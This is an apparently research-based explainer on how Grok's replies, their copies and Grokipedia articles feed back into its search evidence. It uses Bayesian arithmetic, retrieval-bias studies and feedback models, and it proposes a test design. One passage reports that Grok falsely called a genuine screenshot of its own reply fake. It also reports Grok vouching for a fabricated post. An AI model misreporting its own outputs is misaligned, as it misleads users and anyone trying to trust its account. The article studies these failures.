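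People who passed the claim on made its source look better than it was. The post with the draft in its corner credited unnamed "analysts". The Alaskan commentator Suzanne Downing told viewers that "Community notes researchers" had matched the clip to 2017 through reverse image searches, which look for earlier copies of a picture online. There is no sign of any such search. She also put the 2017 crowd at about 40,000, which matches the Boston police commissioner's estimate. That figure came from a sound original source, but it described a different crowd from the one in the clip.

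#### The evidence that the footage was new

Jacobson and Tuquero used a television monitoring service to establish that MSNBC had aired the footage at about 11:35 a.m. on 18 October. Because the network was accused of passing off old footage as live, they also had to find out when the footage was filmed.

BBC Verify ran reverse image searches on several frames and found no copies from before the rally. That counts against the 2017 date, but BBC Verify warns that search engines miss some old material and that some old footage was never online.

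Footage from other broadcasters was more convincing. Jacobson and Tuquero found that four Boston stations and one in New Hampshire had aired similar views the same day. BBC Verify matched the signs, the tent and the position of the stage in local footage. Thompson found that one of the stations, NBC10, was showing live aerial pictures at 11:15 a.m., twenty minutes before MSNBC's clip. If MSNBC's pictures were from 2017, several other broadcasters must have made the same mistake or joined the same deception.

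Thompson also compared the clip with footage from 2017, when police and barricades kept counter-protesters away from a small rally at the park's bandstand. The 2025 crowd stood in a different part of the Common. This comparison is the most useful check when someone claims that a video is from an earlier event, because it tests the alleged match directly. MSNBC also told Thompson that the clip was from 18 October 2025, but the network was defending itself.

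Grok eventually corrected its answer and began citing BBC Verify after one of the team's journalists posted on X. The correction relies on an open chain with a good root source, because BBC Verify had examined the footage itself. The note-writing program also corrected itself, in a post that included a screenshot of its wrong note.

While Grok was still giving the wrong date, its evidence pool included screenshots of its own replies. Some of its later errors could have come from those screenshots, which would make those branches closed loops. Nobody has published the search results that would show whether this happened.

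### "MechaHitler" as a surname

The clearest case on record of Grok drawing on its own earlier output is the surname incident of July 2025, in which Grok 4 picked up the meme about its "MechaHitler" posts. The name belongs to a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and Grok later called its use of the name "pure satire", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

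Grok's surname answer came from a search, the search turned up a meme, and the meme came from Grok's own posts. Those posts, which NPR documented, are the original source of the idea that Grok goes by that name, though the name itself came from a game. The evidence for the search is xAI's statement, which Willison quotes in full. The company could see records that outsiders could not, and it had little reason to invent an embarrassing fault. But its statement doesn't identify the pages Grok found or give the text of any answer.

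The surname incident is less useful as a guide to news claims than it looks. Reports that Grok had called itself MechaHitler were true, and they were relevant to a question about what Grok calls itself. The mistake was to treat an outburst from one week as a settled name. In the flooded street example, Grok's posts cannot change when the photographer took the picture. The surname incident proves that a search can return Grok's own words to it, but it doesn't show how often that happens when the question is about a photograph. xAI's fix was also narrow, telling the model to distrust outside sources about its own identity.

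### Checking a screenshot of a reply

When a trace leads to a picture of a Grok reply, the investigator first has to check whether Grok wrote it. The most direct way is to search Grok's account on X for the exact wording. If that fails, the question shown above the reply may still be online, with other people's reactions beneath it. Web archives sometimes have a copy of the page.

Screenshots taken by several people, with different crops or view counts, are better evidence than one image that thousands have reposted. A screen recording of someone opening the reply in X is better than a screenshot, but it isn't conclusive, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser before recording.

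Failing to find the Grok reply shown in a screenshot is weaker evidence of fabrication than people tend to think. In the sample by Mei and colleagues, about 15% of Grok's replies were unavailable after 48 hours. If half of all such screenshots are genuine and 15% of the genuine replies are gone, a screenshot whose reply is missing has about an 87% chance of being fabricated. But embarrassing replies are probably the most likely to disappear. If 60% of those are gone, the chance falls to about 63%.

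Asking Grok doesn't settle where a claim came from, because it can give false accounts of its own posts. On 6 July 2025, a user asked it whether there was evidence that Musk had interacted with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Grok answered in the first person, as if it were Musk. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) reports that the reply went viral and that Grok apologised for it in a follow-up post. Almost a day later, the original reply was gone. Grok then told users that the screenshot was fake, telling one, "I don't respond in first person as Elon", but the Spitfire News writer had a screen recording of the original.

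A month earlier, Grok had made the opposite mistake. An invented screenshot appeared to show Musk insulting the White House official Stephen Miller. The Hill's *Musk rebukes Grok for verifying fabricated X post* reports that when a user asked about it, Grok replied that the post "likely existed and was deleted". Grok said this would be consistent with "Musk's pattern of deleting controversial posts", according to Mediaite's *‘FFS!’ Musk Forced to Shut Down Wild Claim*. Musk answered that the screenshot was fake.

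In each case, Grok judged what the supposed author was likely to have written. Unless the missing post turns up in a search or the thread, Grok has only the screenshot and its own estimate of what is plausible. Plausibility is a poor test for an embarrassing reply, which attracts attention because nobody expected it. The denial also becomes a new post that Grok might find in a later search and treat as confirmation that the screenshot was fake.

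### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025. Because Grok also assembles the articles' citations, the encyclopaedia can bring its earlier answers back into the evidence pool.

Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the whole encyclopaedia, within days of its launch. They found 1,050 citations to Grok conversations that users had made public, and 232 to the @grok account. These numbers are tiny for a work of that size, but Grokipedia still cited shared Grok conversations more than twice as often as it cited Wikipedia and its sister sites, which received 445 citations between them. More than half of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, so the real source of a passage is often missing from its footnotes. An investigator should compare a Grokipedia article with the Wikipedia article of the same name before following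 its citations.

One article that cites a Grok conversation is on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. It cites the conversation for the claim that the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal had affected public trust in Belgian institutions. The conversation begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok's answer contains the claim and ends by describing its findings as "some solid, some speculative", a caveat the article omits.

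This is a closed loop of citations, although an encyclopaedia article isn't a reply to a user, and a different version of the model may have written it. Triedman and Mantzarlis call the pattern "LLM auto-citogenesis". The claim about public trust could still be correct, but to check it, someone would have to look past the conversation to whatever Grok relied on for its answer.

Grokipedia now cites itself. In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 269 citations to grokipedia.com in 29 of 1,000 articles, including those on Iran and Israel. They had found none in a set of 69 articles from November 2025, but that is weak evidence that self-citation has grown. If 2.9% of articles had already cited Grokipedia in 2025, a random sample of 69 would still contain no such article about 13% of the time.

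PolitiFact points out that Grokipedia articles often carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok". Readers could mistake this for an independent check, although Grok also wrote the article. PolitiFact found that where Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new material often had no citation, so an investigator has no cited source to check.

There is less evidence that Grok cites Grokipedia when it answers people on X. xAI's sample code suggests that the developer search tool can reach the site, but it doesn't show what the public bot does. Other companies' chatbots do cite it. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that its content has appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Claude. An extract from The Verge in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* adds Perplexity and Google's Gemini, but describes Grokipedia as a minor source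 overall. A claim could therefore pass from Grok to Grokipedia, then to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and back to X in a user's post that doesn't mention Grok. The post would look like independent support from the chatbot, and only someone who opened the chatbot's citations would find that the claim came from Grokipedia.

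## Why copies of one answer get counted as separate evidence

Suppose five posts date the flood photograph to 2021, and all of them got the date from one reply by Grok. Together they provide no more evidence than that reply. A chatbot that counts them as five separate sources will be far too confident in that date.

### What a copy is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before anyone looks at the posts, that the photograph is old. The odds are the probability that it is old divided by the probability that it is new, so they are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Then a search turns up Grok's reply dating the picture to 2021. The weight of that reply depends on how often Grok is right about such things. If it calls 60% of old photographs old, but also 20% of new ones, then the reply is three times as likely if the picture really is old. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies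 the odds by that ratio:

0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43%.

Now suppose the search also returns four copies of the reply. If all five posts were independent, each would multiply the odds by 3, and together they would multiply them by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243:

0.25 × 243 = 60.75, which is a probability of 60.75 ÷ 61.75, or 98%.

| Posts counted as independent | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the photograph is old |
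|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 | 87% |
| 4 | 81 | 95% |
| 5 | 243 | 98% |

If four of the posts are pure copies, the right answer is still 43%, because a pure copy multiplies the odds by 1. For example, a user who repeats 5% of the Grok replies she reads, without looking at the pictures, has a 5% chance of repeating this one whether the photograph is old or new. Her post is therefore not evidence of the photograph's age.

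Real users pay more attention to whether an answer is true. Somebody who half recognises the street may hesitate to repeat a wrong date. If people repeat 6% of true answers and 5% of false ones, each copy multiplies the odds that the answer is true by 1.2, and four copies raise the probability from 43% to 61%. If false claims are more exciting and spread more easily, a copy is evidence against the claim. Neither effect would make a copy count nearly as much as an independent witness.

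Even when Grok works out a second reply afresh, that reply isn't independent of the first. If the flood photograph resembles a famous picture from 2021, Grok will probably make the same mistake whenever somebody asks. Suppose after calling a photograph old once, Grok does so again 95% of the time if the photograph is old and 90% of the time if it is new. The second reply then multiplies the odds that the photograph is old by 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. Ten users who get the same date from Grok have little more evidence than the first one had.

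A language model doesn't apply Bayes' rule when it reads search results, so it may not conclude what the calculation shows it should. Copies can gain undeserved weight when the search ranks posts and again when the model reads them, and researchers have run experiments on both steps.

### Whether search favours machine-written text

Semantic search usually relies on a *neural retriever*, a model that turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers best match the query's. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether these retrievers treat human and machine text alike. They took 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages and had Llama 2, a language model made by Meta, rewrite each one without changing its meaning. When they searched the originals and rewrites together,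 the neural retrievers tended to rank the rewrites higher, an effect they named *source bias*.

Later work has narrowed this 2023 finding. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, first reproduced it. On the scientific abstracts, a retriever called ANCE put a relevant human-written passage first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant rewrite first for 24.7%. But all the retrievers in that comparison had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with passages marked as relevant, so they also tested retrievers that had not yet gone through that stage of training.

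One of them, Contriever, originally preferred human text. It put a relevant human abstract first for 27.7% of queries and a rewrite first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Its preference also reversed on the Wikipedia passages. Another retriever, E5, started with a strong preference for machine text on the abstracts and for human text on Wikipedia. Retrievers can therefore pick up source bias in training, and a company's choice of training data could strengthen or weaken it.

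*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion after testing 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 retriever-dataset pairings, and the difference was statistically significant in 61. General-purpose models gave mixed results, and one, BCE, favoured human text on 12 of the 14 datasets.

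Researchers agree less about the cause. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, argue that retrievers score text too highly when it has low perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict it easily. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable than the rest, as machine text is, so a retriever could learn to give that style higher scores. But across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and a retriever's score was never stronger than −0.033, which accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in scores. Xion and Nejdl, using a different test, also found that perplexity explained little.

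Keyword search is less consistent. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that it sometimes favours human text and sometimes machine text.

It isn't public which retriever Grok's semantic search uses or how xAI trained it, so these results can't show whether Grok's own replies have an advantage. Even if they do, the advantage wouldn't extend to copies that people write in their own words, such as a user's "that flood pic is from 2021", because it comes from a retriever that favors machine-written text.

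Grok's replies may have a simpler advantage because they answer the same question the next user asks. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) drew 200 questions from each of four datasets, had language models write five documents for each question, and added these to a collection of human text. With a neural retriever called BGE, the machine-written documents filled 81% to 86% of the top five places, depending on the dataset. With keyword search, they filled 20% to 58%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these documents may have ranked highly because they were relevant, not because of bias. A reply to "is this flood photo from today?" would also match the next version of that question well, whereas the photographer's caption may name only the street.

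### How models read repeated and self-written text

*Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that systems which search before answering regularly put the same passage into the model's input more than once. Removing the duplicates didn't measurably lower the quality of the answers, as one would expect if a copy adds no information. But this kind of filter only catches passages that match character for character. Catching a paraphrase or a screenshot caption would require grouping posts by their root source.

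Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how much repetition matters. They gave 13 openly available language models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. For example, two tables attributed to different sources might give the same person different nationalities, and the researchers asked the model which was right. Across 7,440 pairs, each shown in both orders, the models tended to favour government agencies most, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last.

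Repetition could reverse that order. Models switched to the less credible source's claim when it appeared more than once, although the repetition added no evidence. This recent result shows the double-counting error in a controlled setting. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect by up to 79.2% with extra training, so it isn't unavoidable in language models. They tested models from four families, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Grok wasn't among them, so we don't know whether it makes the same mistake, or how badly.

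Two other findings from Schuster and colleagues are relevant to X. All 13 models tended to side with sources that had larger audiences, measured for social media users by follower counts. If Grok does the same, a well-known account that repeats one of its replies could sway it more than an eyewitness with few followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still picked a side in most cases, even though nothing in the tables could resolve the conflict.

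An older experiment, *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), gave each model questions with two short passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one that the model had generated earlier. It kept only questions for which exactly one passage led to the right answer. On questions from a Google dataset, GPT-4 answered correctly 91.34% of the time when its own passage led to the right answer, but only 17.69% of the time when the Wikipedia passage did. The passages were of similar length and appeared in random order, so neither length nor order explains the gap.

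GPT-3.5 preferred its generated passage even on questions where its answer from memory differed from both passages. It followed the generated passage 67.83% of the time on those questions and the Wikipedia passage 12.91% of the time, so it was not only sticking to what it already believed. The models also favoured passages by other language models, though usually less strongly than their own.

In the experiment, models seem to have preferred generated passages because these resembled the question more closely and were complete, whereas retrieved passages often began or ended mid-thought. When the researchers cut the generated passages off in the same way, the models' preference for them weakened. On a scale from −1 (always following the retrieved passage) to 1 (always following the generated one), GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.48. A reply by Grok on X is short, complete and written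 to fit the question, so it shares both features with the generated passages.

The gap between 91% and 18% probably overstates the problem for ordinary questions. The test only used questions on which the two passages led to different answers. The 17.69% figure comes from 763 such questions, out of more than 12,000 candidates. GPT-4 had already written something wrong for each of them, and these may be the mistakes it is most likely to accept. The models also date from 2023, and later ones may handle conflicting passages better.

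Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, also found that models favor passages that match the wording of the question. They collected web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, showed models one passage from each side, and recorded which side the models agreed with. Adding scientific references to a passage didn't make models more likely to agree with it and sometimes made them less likely to. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made them substantially more likely to agree. The study used models from 2023 or earlier, but the finding suggests why a reply that begins "No, this photo is from 2021" could beat a caption that doesn't mention 2021 because nobody had suggested that date when it was written.

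Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict which ones it will follow. Wan and colleagues found little relation between the passages a model rated as convincing and those that changed its answer. In 38 of the 195 cases Schuster and colleagues examined, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when choosing between facts. Grok could therefore state that it gives its earlier posts no weight and still follow them.

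### The reproduction ratio

These experiments concern single answers. Whether errors spread depends on the *reproduction ratio*, the average number of further wrong answers that one wrong answer causes through its copies. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections.

In an invented example, users ask Grok about the flood photograph 200 times a day. Each wrong answer leads to 2 copies that a search can find for 3 days. Each copy adds 0.002 to the chance that a request retrieves the wrong date, and retrieving it adds 0.5 to the chance that Grok gets the answer wrong.

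The two copies are findable during 3 × 200 = 600 requests. Between them they cause 2 × 600 × 0.002 = 2.4 retrievals, and half of those produce an error that would not otherwise have happened:

2 × 3 × 200 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 1.2

Each wrong answer therefore causes 1.2 more. A hundred wrong answers lead to 120, those lead to 144, and the number keeps growing as long as the conditions hold.

If users make only one copy per wrong answer, the ratio falls to 0.6. Because this is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, but it still produces many more errors first. A hundred fresh errors cause 60 more, which cause 36, then about 22, and so on. The total is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 250, so the copies multiply the initial errors by 2.5.

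The last number in the calculation is the easiest to misjudge. It is the error that a retrieved copy *adds*, so it depends on how often Grok would have been wrong anyway. If Grok misdates a photograph 80% of the time with a clean pool, copies can add at most 0.2. The ratio in the example then can't exceed 0.48, even if Grok adopts the answer in every copy it finds. If Grok would have linked the Gaza photographs to Iraq or Yemen nearly every time because of how they looked, a loop could have added few errors. Copies can do the most damage on claims that Grok would usually get right without them.

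The assumed 200 requests a day may also be too high. Wack and Warren's 10% sample averaged only 1.25 queries per post, so 200 a day would be typical of a viral picture but not of most posts. Even viral pictures lose their audience. If requests halve every day, from 200 to 100 to 50, the copies of a first-day error can be found during only 350 requests instead of 600, and the ratio drops from 1.2 to 0.7. For an error made a day later, it is 0.35.

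Growth at 1.2 is also slow. With a steady 200 requests a day and copies that last three days, the daily number of errors takes about five and a half days to double. The dispute over Mariam Dawwas's picture lasted about three days. A loop could still have caused many errors in that time, but only with more copies, more requests or a higher chance of retrieval than in this example.

The multiplication works only while the chances are small. A thousand copies can't raise the chance of retrieval by 2, because no probability exceeds 1. If Grok retrieves several copies together, the fifth may affect its answer less than the first because the answer already reflects the claim, or more because five posts look like agreement. None of the five numbers is public for Grok, and measuring the last one requires asking Grok the same question with and without the copies.

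### How early answers can fix later ones

An average also doesn't show the effect of luck. Grok may happen to be right or wrong the first three times somebody asks about the flood, and the pool then fills with answers of the same kind. The standard model of this process is the *Pólya urn*, named after the mathematician George Pólya.

The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Suppose a red ball is a post with the wrong date and a blue ball is a post with the right one. Drawing a ball is then like Grok finding a post, and the added ball is Grok's new reply, which repeats the post's date and joins the pool.

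The first draw is red half the time. If it is, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely, whereas 100 coin tosses would nearly always give close to 50 heads.

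The early draws affect the outcome most. If the first three are red, the urn holds four red balls and one blue, and red has a 94% chance of keeping the majority in the long run. If three reds come in a row when the urn already holds 26 of each colour, they raise red's share only from 50% to 53%.

On average, though, the share of each colour stays the same. If 30% of the balls are red now, the expected share of red is still 30% after one more draw or a thousand. Feedback of this kind would make each of Grok's answers harder to change, whether right or wrong, but it wouldn't make Grok less accurate over many questions.

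The closest experiment to this is the second part of the *Spiral of Silence* study. Chen and colleagues had language models answer questions using search results, added the answers to the searchable collection, and repeated the process for ten rounds. Average accuracy barely changed. Many answers switched between right and wrong at first, but by the end fewer than 1% switched from one round to the next. By then, human text had fallen below 10% of the top 50 search results.

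That last figure is less dramatic than it looks, because if five models each add a document per question in every round, ten rounds leave about 50 machine documents on each question, enough to fill the top 50. No human wrote anything new during those rounds. The models also stayed the same throughout the main simulation, so little besides the search results could have changed their answers.

X differs from both the urn and the simulation because outside evidence keeps arriving. Photographers post other frames, residents recognise shops, and news agencies publish captions. Suppose one in ten new posts about the flood draws on real evidence and gives the right date, while the other nine repeat posts drawn at random from the pool. The wrong date will eventually disappear, whatever the first few answers were, but slowly, because each new post changes the mix less as the pool grows. The pool has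 to become about a thousand times larger for the expected share of wrong posts to halve. If half of the new posts bring real evidence, the pool only has to become four times larger.

These figures assume that each repetition follows one randomly chosen post. Schuster and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models tended to follow the majority of what they read, which makes an early error harder to correct. Suppose the nine repeated posts in every ten come from a chatbot that reads three random posts and gives the majority answer. Once more than two thirds of a large pool is wrong, the wrong share settles at about 83%, even though every outside post is right. At that level, three random posts have a wrong majority 93% of the time, and because the chatbot writes nine tenths of the new posts, about 83% of them are wrong too. The wrong date can persist this way only if outside posts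 make up no more than one in nine.

In practice, Grok is probably less likely to get stuck than this. Users delete some copies, and newer posts push others down the search results. Grok may give one link to a picture archive more weight than a dozen remarks. It may also see the photograph when somebody asks about it, and it can disagree with everything the search returns. Grok went back to the wrong date for Hana's photograph after giving the correct one, which suggests that neither answer had become fixed.

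### Correct answers come back too

Recycling Grok's answers might make it more accurate if most of them are right, since its right answers enter the pool in the same way as its wrong ones. There is some evidence for this. When Chen and colleagues first added machine-written answers to a collection of trivia sources, keyword search found a text containing the right answer in its top five results for 82.0% of questions, up from 62.5%.

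Whether reusing earlier answers helps depends on how often Grok is right without them and on whether its mistakes are independent. If three independent answers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time. Following the majority helps with questions Grok usually gets right and hurts with those it usually gets wrong. If Grok makes the same mistake every time because a picture resembles an older one, the majority of three answers is no more reliable than a single answer.

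The stable average in the *Spiral of Silence* study hides this division. By the tenth round, a model's top five results almost always included the right answer when it answered correctly, and almost never did when it answered wrongly. On one dataset, the proportion of questions with a right answer among the top five fell by an average of 21.4% between the first round and the last, mostly because right answers disappeared from the results for questions the models were getting wrong. Somebody checking one of those wrong answers by searching the same collection would have found almost only results that agreed with it.

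Recycling Grok's answers is a particular problem with news photographs because people start asking about them before most of the evidence is available. Suppose Grok misdates the flood 40 times on the first day and each wrong answer is copied twice, making 120 posts with the wrong date. The next day a fact-checker publishes the right date, and 20 people share it. Only 21 of the 141 posts are correct, so a search that returned ten of them at random would usually include only one or two correct posts.

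Copies of a reply, counted as separate evidence, can outweigh a source that is much stronger evidence than the reply itself. Suppose a news agency's caption gives today's date, and such a caption is 20 times as likely if the photograph is new as if it is old. Grok's single reply justified a 43% chance that the picture is old, and dividing those odds by 20 lowers the chance to 4%. But if Grok has counted the reply and its four copies as five independent pieces of evidence, it starts from odds of 60.75 to 1. Dividing by 20 leaves odds of about 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance that the picture is old.

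Schuster and colleagues saw models change which source they favored in a similar situation, where one credible source contradicted a repeated claim from a weaker one. The same mistake can also favor a correction. If 20 newspapers reprint the agency's caption, a chatbot that counts each reprint as separate evidence will be overconfident about the date, even though the date is right.

Evidence is most likely to help when it is published before Grok's first answers, because Grok may then get those right and the copies will repeat the correct date. But early publication isn't enough if Grok doesn't find the evidence or rejects it. AP published its story about Yazan early, and Grok still gave the wrong answer under Sanders's post.

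## Testing whether earlier replies cause the later errors

If Grok dates the flood photograph to 2021 on Monday and again on Tuesday, the Monday reply may have caused the Tuesday one. There are four other possible causes, and changing the evidence pool and asking Grok again would give different results depending on the cause.

### Five causes of a repeated error

| Cause | Effect of changing the pool | Other signs |
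|---|---|---|
| Grok misreads the picture the same way each time | None | It errs just as often without searching |
| Random variation between runs | None beyond chance | Identical requests get different answers minutes apart |
| The wording of the request | None, if the wording stays the same | Rephrasing the question changes the error rate |
| Other users' false posts | Errors fall when those posts go, even if every copy of Grok's answer stays | The posts are older than Grok's first reply, or give their own reasons |
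| Copies of Grok's earlier answer | Errors fall when the copies go and everything else stays | The wrong answers share odd details with the copies |

Every cause in the table except the copies can produce a new error. The causes can also combine, so a test has to estimate how much the copies contribute.

Random variation alone can look like a relapse after a correction. If Grok is wrong half the time regardless of what it reads, there is a one in eight chance that any three consecutive answers will be wrong, then right, then wrong again.

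The wording of a question can greatly affect Grok's answer. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, reports that Grok will explain either why it apologised to a certain X user or why it didn't, depending on which one the user asks about. "Isn't this the 2021 flood?" is a similarly leading question. If the user got the date from Grok, the question repeats Grok's own claim back to it without any search. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses a coding scheme that marks whether a new request in a conversation refers back to the model's earlier answers. Researchers could sort requests on X in the same way and separately analyse those that mention an earlier reply.

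### The fake airport video

The best evidence that new text in the pool changes Grok's answers comes from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. An X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, presented it as Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion Airport, and dared people to check it with Grok. The video drew over 6.8 million views. When the uploader tagged Grok, Grok called the video "likely fabricated", but other users kept asking. DFRLab counted 353 requests and 312 replies.

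Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport. The figure was 34% including replies that accepted the damage as real but placed it at another airport. The earliest screenshot of the note is from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. X doesn't record when a note first appears, so the delay may have been longer. In all, 67 replies cited the note as evidence that the video was fake. DFRLab found that Grok's accuracy improved, although some replies still called the footage real.

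This is a natural experiment, because an event outside the researchers' control split the replies into those written before and after the note. The requests may have changed too, and news coverage was growing. But Grok cited the note as its evidence almost as soon as anyone is known to have seen it, so the note very probably changed some answers.

The note changed fewer than 67 of Grok's replies. Before the note, about two thirds of Grok's replies avoided confirming the damage, and many of the later ones would have done so without it. If the 67 later requests were otherwise like the earlier ones, the note prevented about 23 wrong answers (34% of 67). DFRLab doesn't give the error rate after the note, so nobody can calculate the effect directly.

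The study doesn't show that Grok's own replies have the same effect. The note was a new correction from outside, and X displayed it on the disputed post, whereas each of Grok's replies appeared under one user's question.

Some details count against a strong loop. Grok had given the uploader the right answer, yet about a third of its replies before the note were wrong. The wrong replies also varied, with some placing the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Copies of a single answer would more likely have named the same airport. Grok also claimed to read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Sometimes it both confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, when the pool can hardly have changed. Random variation and misreading explain these details better than copying does.

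A weaker loop could still have added errors. In that case, the share of replies that were wrong should have risen before the note as wrong replies accumulated. DFRLab gives only one figure for the whole period, which can't show whether the share rose.

Consistent answers don't prove copying either. DFRLab also examined more than 170 replies about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli asset, and Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim. It could have been copying its earlier replies, or reaching the same sensible answer each time.

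Outside text also entered Grok's answers quickly in 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker. There were three on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, then 147 on the day of the attack and 214 the day after. This is weaker evidence than the airport video, because many more people must have been asking about Iran.

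Researchers could repeat the airport comparison on other posts. In Wack and Warren's sample, 968 of the posts people asked Grok about had a displayed note, but only 55 had one before the first request. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that request. To study Grok's own replies in the same way, researchers would need an event that removed those replies but left the other evidence in place.

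### How often Grok is wrong anyway

A test for a loop needs a baseline error rate, and the published figures are a rough guide.

In a February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared the verdicts of the Grok and Perplexity bots with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Developer versions of Grok agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

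A September 2026 revision used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. According to Wack and Warren, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, a difference of about three posts. This result doesn't show that the public bot had improved, because the sample was different and the newer figure may describe a developer version.

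Agreement of 54.5% doesn't mean that Grok was wrong 45.5% of the time. Professionals agree with each other only about 60% of the time, and they often disagree over judgement calls, such as how misleading a half-true post is. The date of a photograph leaves less room for judgement.

Wack and Warren also had Perplexity's search model judge 600 of the requests. When it reached a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of Grok's "false" ones. These figures may overstate Grok's accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake, as Grok and Le Chat did with the photograph of Mariam Dawwas.

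Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots on the kind of picture that causes these disputes. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check, and asked again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok was wrong in 23 of the 33 cases listed from before the fact-checks were published. For example, it said that an AI-generated picture of Jewish charity ambulances on fire was real.

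Grok made only three of the errors listed from after publication. It still said that an AI-generated protest video and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant were real. It also corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so these counts don't give an error rate, but they suggest that a published fact-check usually helps.

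Full Fact used the developer channel, where answers don't become posts on X, so Grok can't have found its own test answers there when it repeated the two errors. It could still have found the public bot's replies about the same pictures, but the simpler explanation is that it misjudged the pictures both times.

OpenAI and Google objected that the developer channel doesn't represent what ordinary users get. OpenAI added that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. X didn't respond.

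### A test with xAI's developer tool

xAI's X Search tool lets programmers limit posts by date and exclude chosen accounts, which makes a rough test possible. It would work like this for the flood photograph:

1. Find Grok's first wrong reply and record its time.
2. Write one neutral question, such as "When was this photo taken?", and attach the image file.
3. Ask the question 200 times under each of four settings, in random order, with the same model and instructions. Random order matters because new posts and model updates will then affect all four settings about equally.
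4. Save every answer, search and citation.
5. Have people who don't know which setting produced an answer grade it.

| Setting | Posts the search may return | Images in those posts |
|---|---|---|
| Early posts | Those from before the first wrong reply | On |
| All posts | No limit | On |
| No @grok | All except posts by the @grok account | On |
| No images | No limit | Off |

The tester has to switch image reading on for the first three settings.

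xAI charges $5 for every thousand posts fetched, so the 44 posts in its sample record cost 22 cents. At that rate, the searches for 800 runs would cost $176. The text the model reads and writes is charged separately.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) offers a method for grading large numbers of answers. Software first grades the answers it can match mechanically, such as those that state a year. A language model from outside the tested families then reviews the rest. It can pass an answer, but only a person can fail one. For the flood, the testers should decide beforehand how to count an answer such as "possibly 2021".

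#### An invented result

Suppose Grok gives the wrong date in 60 of 200 runs (30%) with early posts and 110 of 200 (55%) with all posts, a difference of 25 percentage points. The 30% baseline is close to DFRLab's figure for the airport video.

Some of the difference could be luck. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary if somebody repeated the whole test, is

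√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200) = 0.048, or 4.8 points.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 16 to 34 points. Chance alone is a poor explanation for a difference that large, so something in the later posts made Grok do worse.

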